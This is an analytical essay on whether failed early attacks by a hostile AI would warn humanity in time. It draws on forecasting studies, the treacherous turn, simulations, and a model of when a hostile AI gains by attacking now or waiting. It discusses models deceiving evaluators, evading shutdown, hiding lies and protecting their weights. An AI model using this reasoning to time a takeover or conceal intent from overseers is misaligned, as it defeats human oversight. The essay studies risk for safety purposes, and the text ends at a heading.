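# Would small early attacks by a hostile AI give humanity a usable warning? The arguments and the record of past wars

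## What an early warning is and what has to go right for it to help

Some AI risk researchers worry about a hostile AI, meaning one that acts to take power from people against their will, whatever its motive. They have long disagreed about whether such a system would reveal itself in time for people to respond. One side expects the first attacks to come from systems too weak to win. Those attacks would fail, people would notice, and governments and companies could act before a stronger system tried. The other side replies that weak attacks may never come, because a system able to plan would wait until it was strong, or may come too late for anyone to organise a response.

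Both sides call the early event a "warning shot". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build AI with general human-level abilities, describes and later rejects the common, hopeful prediction that a limited disaster will become AI's "Chernobyl moment" and push rivals to cooperate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also argue against the hopeful view in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", they write, using the term for AIs far more capable than any human, but they allow that a much weaker AI might cause a disaster first. Both sides can therefore accept that a weak system might do something alarming, and much of their disagreement is over whether people would learn the right lesson from it soon enough.

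### Where the term comes from

A literal warning shot is deliberate. A soldier at a checkpoint, for example, fires past a car so that the driver will stop. A hostile AI has no reason to warn anyone, so the phrase is misleading when applied to its failed attempts. Any warning people get from them is a by-product of the failure.

AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term's first use in AI safety writing to Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which uses it without explanation. That may be right for warning shots caused by AI itself, but Nick Beckstead had already used the phrase in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). He was writing about catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions of people without ending the species, and his list of risks included advanced AI, pandemics and geomagnetic storms. People had suggested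 to him in conversation that survivors might treat such a catastrophe as a "warning shot" and prepare better for something worse.

Beckstead was unimpressed by the suggestion because he thought people draw narrow lessons. Advocates of biosecurity still cite the 1918 influenza pandemic, but it did much less to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons.

Christiano was guarded too. He imagined an economy full of AI systems that occasionally fail badly: an automated corporation takes the money and runs, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources. People broadly understand the danger but can't say how large it is, and fixing it is expensive, so they may not manage a response until they have a "clear warning shot". He added that if they are good at catching small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one. *Strategic Preemption* cites a 2019 work by Christiano for the idea that a warning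 shot would bring about global cooperation. If this essay is the one it means, it overstates his claim, which was only that a response might require a warning.

Later writers defined the term in different ways. The EA Forum's *Warning shot*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, reserves it for a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent loss) by making people more concerned. AISafety.info includes any AI-caused event that greatly raises such concern, and notes that some people would count a harmless escape attempt while others insist on something like mass death. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* (2020) requires the event to change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had been sceptical or dismissive. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs*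 (2023) collected these and related terms, such as "fire alarm" and "Sputnik moment", and concluded that people use them inconsistently.

### Gwern's objection

Under all three definitions, an event qualifies only if people react to it. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, objects that this makes the idea circular. A warning shot, he writes, is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Someone who promises to take the risk seriously after a warning shot therefore hasn't said which events would convince them.

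Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened to kill users or report them to the police. Since it could do neither, people found the threats funny. Microsoft treated the behaviour as a bug to patch, and users made songs and memes about it. Gwern expects early attempts at deception or escape to seem similarly clumsy and faintly adorable, like a small child's threats. Near misses can also reassure people. Some see the close calls of the Cold War as proof of its danger, while others point out that no city was destroyed.

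The logical half of this objection is fairly easy to answer if we define the event without reference to what people did about it. A *warning shot* is then a harmful or alarming event that AI causes, that falls short of catastrophe, and that *could* lead people to act, in the sense that the facts, once known, give them a reason to. A *usable warning* is one that people notice, understand and act on adequately before it is too late. With separate terms, we can say that a warning shot occurred and everybody ignored it. Kokotajlo's definition doesn't allow this, and one reply to his post pointed out that COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning shot for pandemics under it.

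The word "could" is still somewhat vague. Sydney might or might not qualify as a very small warning shot, but people can debate that by looking at what Sydney did and what it was evidence of, without first surveying public opinion.

The other half of Gwern's essay still stands, because it is a prediction about how people will behave. He may well be right that they will laugh, patch the flaw and move on.

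### Four events under one name

Even with the definition fixed, four rather different things go by the name.

The first is a failed attack by a hostile AI. In AISafety.info's example, a system with human-level intelligence tries to take over a data centre, and people stop it before it does much harm. Kokotajlo imagined a more dramatic case, in which a system about as clever as a very clever politician escapes and conquers North Korea before anyone stops it.

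Accidents are different because the system isn't trying to gain power, as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. They can still change policy, or appear to. AISafety.info compares AI warning shots to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. AI Impacts rates the harm from that accident as too small to measure, and reports that no new American nuclear plant began construction for decades afterwards. But it adds that utilities had already cancelled many planned plants, so the accident doesn't fully explain the halt.

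Laboratory demonstrations are another kind of evidence, in which researchers set up a situation and watch what a model does. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), says that models in research settings already deceive evaluators and modify code to avoid shutdown. Such evidence takes few resources to produce and can come early, but it is also easy to dismiss. Gwern predicts that the more prompting it takes to coax Sydney-like behaviour out of a newer model, the more readily critics will say that the experimenter put it there.

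Finally, people misuse AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay that favours an immediate halt to frontier AI development, cites a hacking operation that the AI company Anthropic partly disrupted in 2025. An AI agent carried out most of the operation on its own, but it was working for human attackers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists misuse by malicious actors and failure to control powerful AI systems as separate sources of risk.

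Only the failed attack directly tests the disputed claim that a hostile AI would have to start weak and would expose itself by doing so. The other kinds of event are evidence about parts of that claim. A demonstration can show that a model will deceive or resist its operators under some conditions. Accidents and misuse show how quickly people notice trouble, whom they blame and what they do next. People can also draw the wrong lesson from them, as Beckstead's influenza example suggests. For instance, a government that responds to AI-assisted hacking by checking users' identities has done little about an AI that attacks on its own initiative.

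This limits what one can conclude from *Warning shots for AI existential risk*. *Warning shots* concludes that, quite plausibly, no warning shot will ever produce an appropriate response. But it examines AI-assisted pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and leaves rogue AI systems to an appendix and future research. Real events may also be hard to classify. One example is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

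### What kind of warning, and by when

Military intelligence distinguishes *strategic warning*, which shows that an adversary is becoming dangerous, from *tactical warning*, which shows that an attack is imminent. A neighbour that doubles its army and starts printing maps that show your province as its own has given strategic warning, and the useful responses are rearmament and alliances. When it moves field hospitals and fuel trucks up to the border, that is tactical warning, which calls for putting forces on alert immediately.

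A failed attack by a weak AI gives mostly strategic warning. It is evidence that systems built in a certain way will attack people, but it reveals very little about when a stronger one might do so. Quick tactical responses, such as shutting down the system and fixing the vulnerability it used, deal only with that incident. The strategic problem requires slower measures, such as new training methods, laws and agreements between rivals.

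A slow response has to take effect before the *point of no return*, the moment after which no human response can prevent the catastrophe, even if the harm comes later. Christiano's essay describes a scenario in which people hand over more and more of the economy and government to AI systems, until they could no longer recover if many of those systems failed together. Up to that point, the systems have reason to behave because they would lose influence if they didn't. Afterwards they no longer have that reason, and some of them stop cooperating, which leads to the visible disaster. A general who only then discovers that the automated chain of command ignores orders has learned of the problem too late to prevent the catastrophe.

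The Institute for Security and Technology's framework for monitoring loss of control, which Ritika Verma co-wrote, draws a similar line in its five severity levels. At level 3, several warning signs may be converging, but people can still intervene and change course. At level 4, they may start to lose that ability, as the system conceals what it is doing and works against its own safety mechanisms. But that concealment would make it hard to tell which level had been reached.

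### Four conditions

For an early attack to save anyone, four things have to happen:

1. **The AI attacks while it is weak.** This fails if the system makes a *treacherous turn*, behaving well while it is weak and attacking once it expects to win.
2. **People recognise the attack for what it is.** They have to detect it and get the *attribution* right, establishing who or what carried it out, and why.
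3. **Enough time remains.** The *warning window* runs from the first noticeable attack to *decisive capability*, the level at which an AI's attack would succeed despite human resistance. It has to be longer than the *response time*, which covers detecting the attack, attributing it, deciding what to do and doing it. If the point of no return comes before decisive capability, the window closes then.
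4. **People act adequately.** Alarm isn't enough, and neither is action of the wrong kind.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives a longer list, which this one mostly covers. The event should be likely and timely, which are the first and third conditions here. It should also be visceral, sudden, unexpected and attributed to AI, all of which help people recognise it and take it seriously. Finally, it should provoke a backlash against AI development, with a worked-out policy ready to adopt. Someone who thinks better defences might be an adequate response would drop the backlash requirement. But the fourth condition is hard to meet whichever response one thinks is adequate. In the model in *Strategic Preemption*, a warning shot raises every developer's estimate of the harm a disaster would do. That harm would fall equally on the leader and the follower in the race, so it cancels out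 when a developer compares the two positions, and the pressure to race stays the same unless something else changes the payoffs.

The conditions form a chain, so their probabilities multiply, provided that each one assumes the earlier conditions have already held. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that a hostile AI attacks while weak. Given that, suppose a 0.6 chance that people recognise the attack; given both, a 0.5 chance that enough time remains; and given all three, a 0.5 chance that people act adequately. Then

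0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.105,

or about one in ten. These numbers are invented. Nobody has measured any of them, and the sum only shows how moderate doubts compound: a person could think each step at least as likely as not and still have to conclude that the whole chain will probably break. At 0.9 for every step, the product is still only about 0.66.

Calculations like this can also be too pessimistic. Any event looks improbable when it is divided into enough steps, especially if the steps are treated as unrelated. An attack frightening enough for everyone to recognise is also more likely to make them act, so the last factor should perhaps be higher than a first guess. However, a more frightening attack probably requires a more capable system, which leaves less time.

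There may also be more than one warning. If the chance that weak attacks happen at all is still 0.7, but three then occur, each with an independent 0.15 chance (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5) of becoming a usable warning, the chance of at least one usable warning rises from about 0.1 to about 0.27. Assuming independence is optimistic, because the institutions that dismissed the first attack will also be judging the second, with less time left. However, they might have learned from the first.

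The one-in-ten figure is the chance that a warning from an early attack saves humanity, given that a hostile AI already exists. It is not humanity's overall chance of survival, because developers might never build a hostile AI, or laboratory demonstrations and arguments might persuade people to act before any attack.

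## What sceptical and worried forecasters predict

The four probabilities in that chain are made up, but two studies have collected real forecasts on parts of it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller follow-up in the spring of 2023. The first ended a month before ChatGPT came out and the second a few months after, so both show what thoughtful people expected before today's AI systems existed.

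### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Eighty were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics a year or two ahead. The other 89 were experts on AI or on other threats to humanity. Both groups worked in teams, argued, and could revise their answers. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to score the long-range forecasts, so on those questions they rewarded people for predicting what the other forecasters would say.

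The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, counting any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. The median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts.

Each team wrote up its members' reasons. One team argued that a hostile AI would need chips, mines and robot factories, and that people would probably try to stop it while it was still taking these over. The United States has forces around the world, under the sea and, to a limited extent, in space. Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan also have serious capabilities, and any or all of them might join in.

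The same team recorded the opposite worry, that if quadrupling a model's size unexpectedly produced human-level AI, companies and society might be unprepared and might get few chances to correct a safety failure. Another team thought that humans might be too slow to rein in an AI that was suddenly out of control. A third team was divided. Its optimists expected regulation to develop if and when AI became a risk, while others thought the threat was so strange that people might discount it.

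The argument about armies is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the AI visibly seizes factories while it can still lose, and that governments recognise what is happening. Those are the first two conditions for a usable warning. If they hold, the great powers would quite plausibly fight. But if the AI acquired the same factories by trading, with its owners' approval, the armies would have nothing to attack.

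### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

Some participants complained afterwards that discussion in the tournament had been thin and that few of the experts knew much about machine learning. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran the follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, partly to find out whether better discussion would produce more agreement. They brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended many of the worried participants.

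The project lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. They argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's views. By the end, both groups could state each other's arguments well.

The two groups still disagreed. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

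Even the small shift in the worried group owed little to the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, cited the growing attention to AI risk or the prospect of regulation. This counts slightly against the view that only a disaster can make people take the risk seriously, since the release of GPT-4, which involved no attack, had set off much of that attention. But attention is far short of adequate action.

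The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the medians don't measure how common either view is. With eleven people on each side, one or two unusual answers can also move a median a long way. The study is more useful for the reasons people gave.

### What the participants said about the response

The sceptics expected signs of danger to appear early. Dean (the study uses aliases) argued that an AI short of superintelligence would be bad at deceiving humans, who would catch it, and that deception would use up resources and worsen the system's performance. Blake thought that an AI-run project big enough to make the planet uninhabitable "would hardly go unnoticed and uncontested". Blake was more concerned about weapons that an AI could build and use before anyone noticed, such as a new virus, but doubted that AI able to build extinction-level weapons of this kind would arrive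 this century.

Sceptics expected people to react once they noticed the danger. James compared humanity to an immune system, because people act when an AI does something bad, and argued that a bad event alone was therefore no reason to raise the forecast. Other sceptics expected governments to regulate AI and hostile hackers to test any critical system severely. In a call with a worried participant, one of the institute's moderators cited self-driving cars as a technology that regulators had slowed down, and expected a clampdown on AI if there were warning shots.

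James also described a "warning paradox", in which the more people worry about AI, the more they do to make it safe. James's forecast was low partly because safety researchers' forecasts were high, and theirs might be high partly because people like James were relaxed. The argument has some merit, but it can't support much confidence, because the low forecast depends on other people worrying, and nobody would worry if everyone reasoned like James.

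In most of their replies, the worried participants accepted that people would do something. Riley said that regulation usually comes years after the first problems. Governments had responded badly to climate change, despite widespread alarm, and had come very close to nuclear war more than once. Vincent expected strong incentives to let AI systems do more without supervision, and expected models to spread quickly to less responsible developers.

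Both sides thought that rules tend to follow incidents, but they disagreed about whether the delay would matter and whether the rules would be good enough. Their forecasts on regulation are consistent with this. In a quick round of questions, the median worried participant gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the United States would require AI systems to be tested before release, while the median sceptic gave 10%. The worried group expected both more regulation and more catastrophe, perhaps because they thought that AI would become alarming sooner and that the resulting rules would still fall short. I wouldn't rely on this too heavily, though, because a longer exercise about a different list of policies reversed the order, with 50% for the sceptics and 36% for the worried group.

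Ume, one of the worried participants, argued against expecting weak attacks at all. A hostile AI that revealed dangerous abilities would have to be capable enough to gather resources and avoid shutdown, but not capable enough to win, and also stupid enough to reveal itself when its chance of winning was low. Ume thought this combination unlikely. This argument repeats the idea of the treacherous turn and contradicts Dean's claim that weaker systems will be too clumsy to hide.

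One sceptic raised their forecast after considering a period in which AIs have growing control over people but not complete superiority. They compared this period to a "Thucydides Trap", the idea that a rising power and an established one tend to end up at war. A conflict at that stage might give humans a warning, but humans might also lose the conflict.

### What they said about speed

Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. They disagreed sharply about what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

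Someone who expects humans to stay in charge for four more centuries would also expect to have time to respond. James thought that it would take a long time to build a superintelligence, more time for it to go wrong, and another long time before it tried to kill everyone. Ash stressed that people adopt new technology slowly, and added that anything an AI invents, including a weapon, also has to be built and deployed.

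Much of the argument was about whether AI would speed up its own development. Kim, a sceptic, pointed out that many technologies help to improve themselves without setting off runaway progress. Trucks carry truck parts, and computer chips help engineers design better chips. Kim also did not think that a shortage of clever people was holding AI back. AI companies employed a few hundred researchers in a world with millions of very clever people, and could have hired far more if the returns had justified the cost.

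Xander, from the worried group, answered that skilled human researchers are expensive, hard to find and slow to train, whereas a company can copy an AI researcher cheaply. The copies would build better AI, which would do the research even faster. Dean replied that data centres take time and resources to build, and that an AI only as clever as a human wouldn't immediately find a way round this.

Xander's argument about hiring seems stronger to me than Kim's, because cheap copies change the cost that Kim's argument relies on. As Dean argues, data centres still limit speed, at least at first. The evidence since 2023 is relevant to whether there would be enough time to respond.

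The worried view didn't depend on fast progress, however. Pascal imagined AI raising economic growth to 15% a year, then to more than 100% one to ten years later, and gaining the ability to cause an existential catastrophe one to ten years after that. This leaves two to twenty years after growth reaches 15%. But in Pascal's example the AI spends that time winning public favour rather than attacking, so people get no warning and support the changes that later make them easy to kill.

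### The warning-shot questions

Two of the study's questions used the term "warning shot". The simpler one was whether, by 2030, an AI system would kill over 10,000 people or do over $10 billion of damage within three days.

The other, called "Escalating warning shots", required two disasters by 2030. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days. The second had to follow within three years and be larger, with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage. Russia's war on Ukraine followed a similar pattern, with a limited attack in 2014 and a full invasion in 2022, although the gap was eight years.

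Participants spent about ten minutes on each question. Later they spent about an hour on the escalating one, which had some clarifications added. The table gives the median forecasts and how many people would become more or less worried about existential catastrophe if the event happened.

| Question and time spent | Group | Chance of the event by 2030 | Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it happens | More worried / less worried / no change |
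|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot, 10 minutes | Sceptics | 3% | 0.25% | 5 / 2 / 1 |
| | Worried | 17% | 32% | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Escalating, 10 minutes | Sceptics | 0.2% | 0.32% | 6 / 1 / 1 |
| | Worried | 9% | 37% | 6 / 2 / 0 |
| Escalating, 1 hour | Sceptics | 0.25% | 1.3% | 8 / 2 / 1 |
| | Worried | 5% | 17% | 3 / 4 / 0 |

These questions cover misuse of AI as well as failed attempts by a hostile AI to take power, and the two might call for quite different responses. Under the clarifications, a terrorist who used AI to make a much deadlier biological weapon would count, and so would an AI acting on its own. Drones in Ukraine wouldn't count, because similar violence could have happened without AI. A fall in a company's share price wouldn't count as damage.

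The thresholds are also high. An AI that tried to take over a data centre and failed would probably not count, though many people would call that a warning shot. The low percentages are forecasts of disasters and don't cover whether smaller attacks would come first.

Comparing the two questions gives a rough idea of how much each group trusted people to respond. The second disaster in the escalating question is roughly large enough to count as a warning shot by itself. Dividing the chance of escalation by the chance of a warning shot therefore estimates how likely each group thought two disasters of increasing size were, given at least one big one. The result is about 7% for the sceptics (0.2 ÷ 3) and about 53% for the worried group (9 ÷ 17).

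No participant gave either figure, and a ratio of two medians from ten-minute forecasts is crude. If we use the worried group's later forecast of 5%, their figure drops to about 29%. The gap between the groups still fits what the participants said. The sceptics thought a large disaster would probably be the last of its kind for a while, either because people would act or because AI would remain weak, while the worried group thought there was a substantial chance that a worse one would follow.

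### Why the same event moved people in opposite directions

After an hour's thought, eight of the eleven sceptics said that escalating warning shots would make them more worried. Of the seven worried participants who answered, three said they would become more worried and four said they would become less worried.

The sceptics' reaction follows from two beliefs that most of them held: that AI was unlikely to do great harm by 2030, and that society would respond well if it started to. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, two growing disasters would show that both beliefs were wrong. A single disaster would be weaker evidence because it would not disprove the second. Blake said that a limited warning shot might even lower the risk if it raised enough alarm, but that continuing or growing harm would be a reason to worry more.

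It is harder to see why anyone would become less worried after 100,000 deaths, but answers to a related question help explain it. Forecasters considered whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Nine sceptics said this conclusion would make them more worried, and none said less. In the worried group, eight said more and three said less.

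Some of the worried participants saw good news in such a finding because it might lead governments to act, would show that the tests worked, and would mean that people had met a dangerous system and survived. Ume would have lowered a forecast of 60% to 3%, reasoning that a system willing to reveal these abilities was probably friendly. Riley thought the finding would improve the chance of an adequate policy but leave less time to carry it out, and didn't know which effect would be larger.

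The same reasoning applies to escalating attacks. As a toy example, suppose everyone agrees on three possibilities. AI might stay under control, with no risk of catastrophe. It might be dangerous but start with visible attacks, in which case people usually cope and the risk is 10%. Or it might be dangerous and give no warning, with a risk of 80%.

A sceptic gives these possibilities 99%, 1% and 0%, so the overall risk is 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1%. A worried person gives them 60%, 10% and 30%, so the risk is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.80, or 25%. These two risks are the groups' starting medians. If the visible attacks then happen, both people learn that they are in the second case. The sceptic's estimate rises from 0.1% to 10%, and the worried person's falls from 25% to 10%. Their estimates move in opposite directions even though they agree about what the attacks mean.

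The real participants' forecasts didn't converge like this. After two disasters, the median sceptic would still have put the risk at 1.3%, compared with 17% for the worried group. So they also disagreed about how well people would cope once the attacks had begun, and the attacks themselves wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

A lower forecast after a disaster also does not mean that the forecaster thinks the disaster would help. Most participants seem to have considered what kind of world they would be living in if the event had happened, rather than what the event would cause. Someone can think that a world with visible attacks is safer than one with a hidden enemy, and still think that each attack makes things worse.

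I would put little weight on the exact split, because the worried group had no settled view on whether a warning shot would be good news. Their median chance of catastrophe after escalating attacks fell from 37% in the ten-minute round to 17% in the one-hour round, which turned the attacks from a bad sign into a good one. Eight of them answered the first time and seven the second, so part of the change may come from who took part. In the one-hour round, one forecaster in the group gave a 90% chance of catastrophe after such attacks and another gave 6%.

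### How the forecasts look now

Some forecasts of AI progress have already proved too slow. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The median superforecaster also expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, while the median expert expected $65 million. GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost about $60 million to train, according to an early estimate.

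Forecasters in the 2023 study estimated the chance that AI would solve any of a list of famous open problems in mathematics by 2030. The sceptics' median was 20% and the worried group's was 10%, so the sceptics didn't always expect slower progress. But the sceptics said that solving one would hardly change their minds, and their median estimate of the risk would be 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't.

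Early checks on forecasts are somewhat unfair to people who expect slow progress, because a prediction that something will take until 2035 can be proved wrong in 2025, while a prediction of catastrophe by 2100 can't be proved wrong for decades. An accurate forecast about mathematics also doesn't make someone right about how governments behave. Even so, the sceptics were confident in the response partly because they expected there to be a long time to make it, and faster progress weakens that part of their case.

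A survey after the 2022 tournament asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters'.

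## Would a hostile AI attack while it is still weak?

The forecasters in the 2023 study, including Dean and Ume, disagreed about whether a hostile AI would attack while it is still weak. Nobody has yet seen an AI try to take over a country, so most of the argument is theoretical. We can still work out when an early attack would make sense for the AI, and then check which of the assumptions fit how present systems behave.

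### Why a weak system might attack

AI has so far improved through a series of models, each somewhat stronger than the last. If some of them become hostile, there should be a period when they can do serious harm but would probably lose a fight. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for leaving out this period and dividing history into a time when AI is too weak to kill everyone and a time when it would certainly succeed. The reviewer, who has a background in social science and national security, thinks there is a wide range in between, because strong armies sometimes lose through bad luck and brilliant plans sometimes fail. For example, an AI with ordinary human judgement and superhuman hacking skills might feed false signals into radar warning systems to try to start a nuclear war. The attempt might kill everyone or fail completely.

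A system in that range might attack because it misjudges its chances. The blogger titotal calls this the "Leeroy Jenkins principle", after a player in a *World of Warcraft* video who charges at the monsters while his team is still planning and gets them all killed. Similarly, one foolish AI could spoil the plans of more careful ones by revealing that hostile AI exists. titotal argues that there are some fools at every known level of intelligence. For example, Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, believed in ghosts. An AI could likewise be excellent at mathematics but terrible at geopolitics.

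titotal also built a small simulation. A thousand AIs are secretly planning to take over, and each estimates how many years of preparation it needs for a good chance of winning. The right answer is ten. The estimates average ten, with a standard deviation of two years, so about two-thirds of them fall between eight and twelve. Each AI attacks when its own estimate runs out. The first attack therefore comes from whichever AI made the lowest estimate, most often after about 3.8 years. With only ten AIs, it comes after about 7.5 years.

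In another version, developers release the AIs one after another over five years, and the preparation time each new AI needs falls from ten years to one. The median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. The early systems were the worst at judging their own strength, and they were also released first, so they could attack sooner.

The result depends on how quickly AI improves. When titotal spread the releases over fifty years and let the preparation time fall from a hundred years to one, the later and better systems attacked first and won, because even the rash early systems were still preparing. When the preparation time started at seventy years instead, the first attack was premature again.

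These simulations assume that each AI makes its estimate once and never revises it, which seems to make early attacks much too likely. A real system could notice in year three that it controlled almost nothing, and postpone its attack. A system too foolish to do that might also make such a feeble attempt that people laughed at it, as they laughed at Sydney. titotal accepts that one bad attack could reassure people, but thinks they would recognise the danger after a series of stronger ones.

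A sensible AI might attack early too, if it was running out of time. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, which largely determine how it behaves. If AIs want to preserve their weights, as Yudkowsky and Soares suppose in their scenario, retraining threatens them because it changes those weights. The reviewer points out that such an AI may have to attack while its chances are poor, and considers this relatively good news for humans. Developers could also discover the plot, or a rival AI could act first. titotal adds that one attack might set off others, because the remaining plotters would expect a crackdown.

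### Why it might wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "treacherous turn" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines driverless trucks and military drones that have fatal accidents at first, and fewer as they become smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a more general system in an isolated environment, see its behaviour improve as its intelligence grows, and let it out.

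But a hostile system that understands its situation has as much reason to pass the test as a friendly one. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, uses trade to explain why the system's behaviour would later change. An agent does best by cooperating with others, which can look like caring about them, until it is capable enough to get more by taking what it wants.

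Bostrom also describes a treacherous turn that the AI doesn't plan in advance. An AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy, and for a long time the only way to do this is to be helpful and make money. Then it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. An inspector who had examined it a month earlier would have found no hostile plan, because it hadn't thought of one yet.

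In another of his examples, an AI doesn't mind being destroyed because it expects its programmers to build a successor with similar goals. It might then malfunction on purpose in a way that misleads the engineers. They would notice this warning shot and study it carefully, but come away with a false sense of having learned something and trust the next system more, which would leave people worse off.

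The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts part of the weak-start argument. Weaker systems are worse at predicting when people will catch them, so he thinks people will plausibly notice and correct some early attempts to gain power. He would prefer these attempts to come early, when they are easier to control and leave more time to respond. But he expects fewer of them as systems grow more capable, even if nobody has fixed the underlying problem, because the systems can better predict which attempts would fail.

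Developers may accidentally make this worse if they penalise a model whenever they catch it lying, because it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. Detected incidents then become rarer, and people conclude that the earlier ones happened because the models were stupid.

Carlsmith also makes a point in a footnote that seems to me as important as anything in his main text. To seek power, an AI has to understand what power is good for, which is much the same kind of understanding as knowing what happens to an AI that people catch seeking power. The weak-start argument needs a gap between the two, when an AI understands the benefits of power but not the consequences of being caught. If that gap is short, the period of open and clumsy attempts could be very short, or might not happen, even if AI improves gradually.

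A lack of attacks should reassure people only to the extent that they expect hostile systems to be impatient. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the leading systems are hostile, and that friendly ones never attack. If hostile systems had a 20% chance of staying quiet for the next year, a quiet year would lower the 30% to about 8%. If they had an 80% chance of staying quiet, a quiet year would lower it only to about 26%.

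Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has discussed whether people would see warning signs and stop an AI takeover early. He guesses that there would be some signs. He compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, where people can start fighting quite suddenly once they see a chance to act together and win. Until then, they mostly avoid isolated attacks that are sure to fail. He imagines AIs working throughout the economy and generally behaving well, while a few cause trouble that isn't bad enough to make the world give up AI.

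The comparison with human revolts also supports the view that a hostile AI might attack while it is still weak. Russian revolutionaries failed in 1905 before others succeeded in 1917, and the tsar's government had twelve years to act on the warning. Human rebels often move too early because they can't tell how many people will join them. AIs might have the same difficulty, unless they were so alike that each could predict the others.

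### A choice between attacking now and later

A very simple model shows what these arguments depend on. An AI can attack now, or wait and attack later. Success is worth 1 to it. Failure is worth 0, and so is replacement by another system. Let p₀ be its chance of success now, p₁ its chance of success later, and h the chance that its developers replace it before it can try. An attack now is worth p₀, and waiting is worth (1 − h)p₁, so the AI waits if

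(1 − h)p₁ > p₀.

Suppose the AI's chance of success is 0.05 if it attacks now and 0.5 if it attacks later, and h is the chance that it loses the opportunity to attack later. If h is 0.2, waiting gives it a 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 chance of success, far more than 0.05, so it waits. If h is 0.95, waiting gives it only a 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 chance, so it attacks now.

The break-even probability of replacement is h = 1 − p₀/p₁, which is 0.9 here because waiting would improve the AI's chances of success tenfold. Attacking early therefore makes sense only if the AI is more than 90% sure it will be replaced. If waiting would only double its chances, from 0.05 to 0.1, the break-even point falls to 0.5.

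Only a fairly severe misjudgement would change the AI's decision. With h at 0.2 and a correct view of its later chances, the AI attacks only if it believes that p₀ is above 0.40, which is at least eight times the true value. Overconfidence about both periods may cancel out, because an AI that doubles both estimates still waits. But probabilities can't exceed 1, so an extremely overconfident AI expects to gain little by waiting. If it puts its chances at 0.9 now and 0.95 later, waiting is worth only 0.76, so it attacks immediately. The Leeroy Jenkins principle depends on the AI being this overconfident.

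The model also assumes that the AI's chances improve with time, which may not be true. AI as a whole gets stronger because companies train new AIs, but this does not automatically improve existing ones. An existing AI might gain money, computers or access to important systems, but people's defences would also be improving, with help from newer AIs. For some AIs, p₁ could well be lower than p₀, and those have no reason to wait even if h is 0.

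Much then depends on what the AI thinks of its successor. Bostrom's AI that doesn't mind its own destruction would not count replacement as worth 0. If we call its value r, the AI waits when

(1 − h)p₁ + hr > p₀.

In the desperate case, where h is 0.95, setting r to 0.1 makes staying quiet worth 0.025 + 0.095 = 0.12, so the AI now waits instead of attacking. The break-even value of r is a little under 0.03. An AI that is almost certain to lose its place would therefore still keep quiet if it thought its successor had even a 3% chance of achieving the same goals. The argument from desperation works only for an AI that cares about its own survival or expects the next model to have quite different goals.

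### What a peaceful arrangement changes

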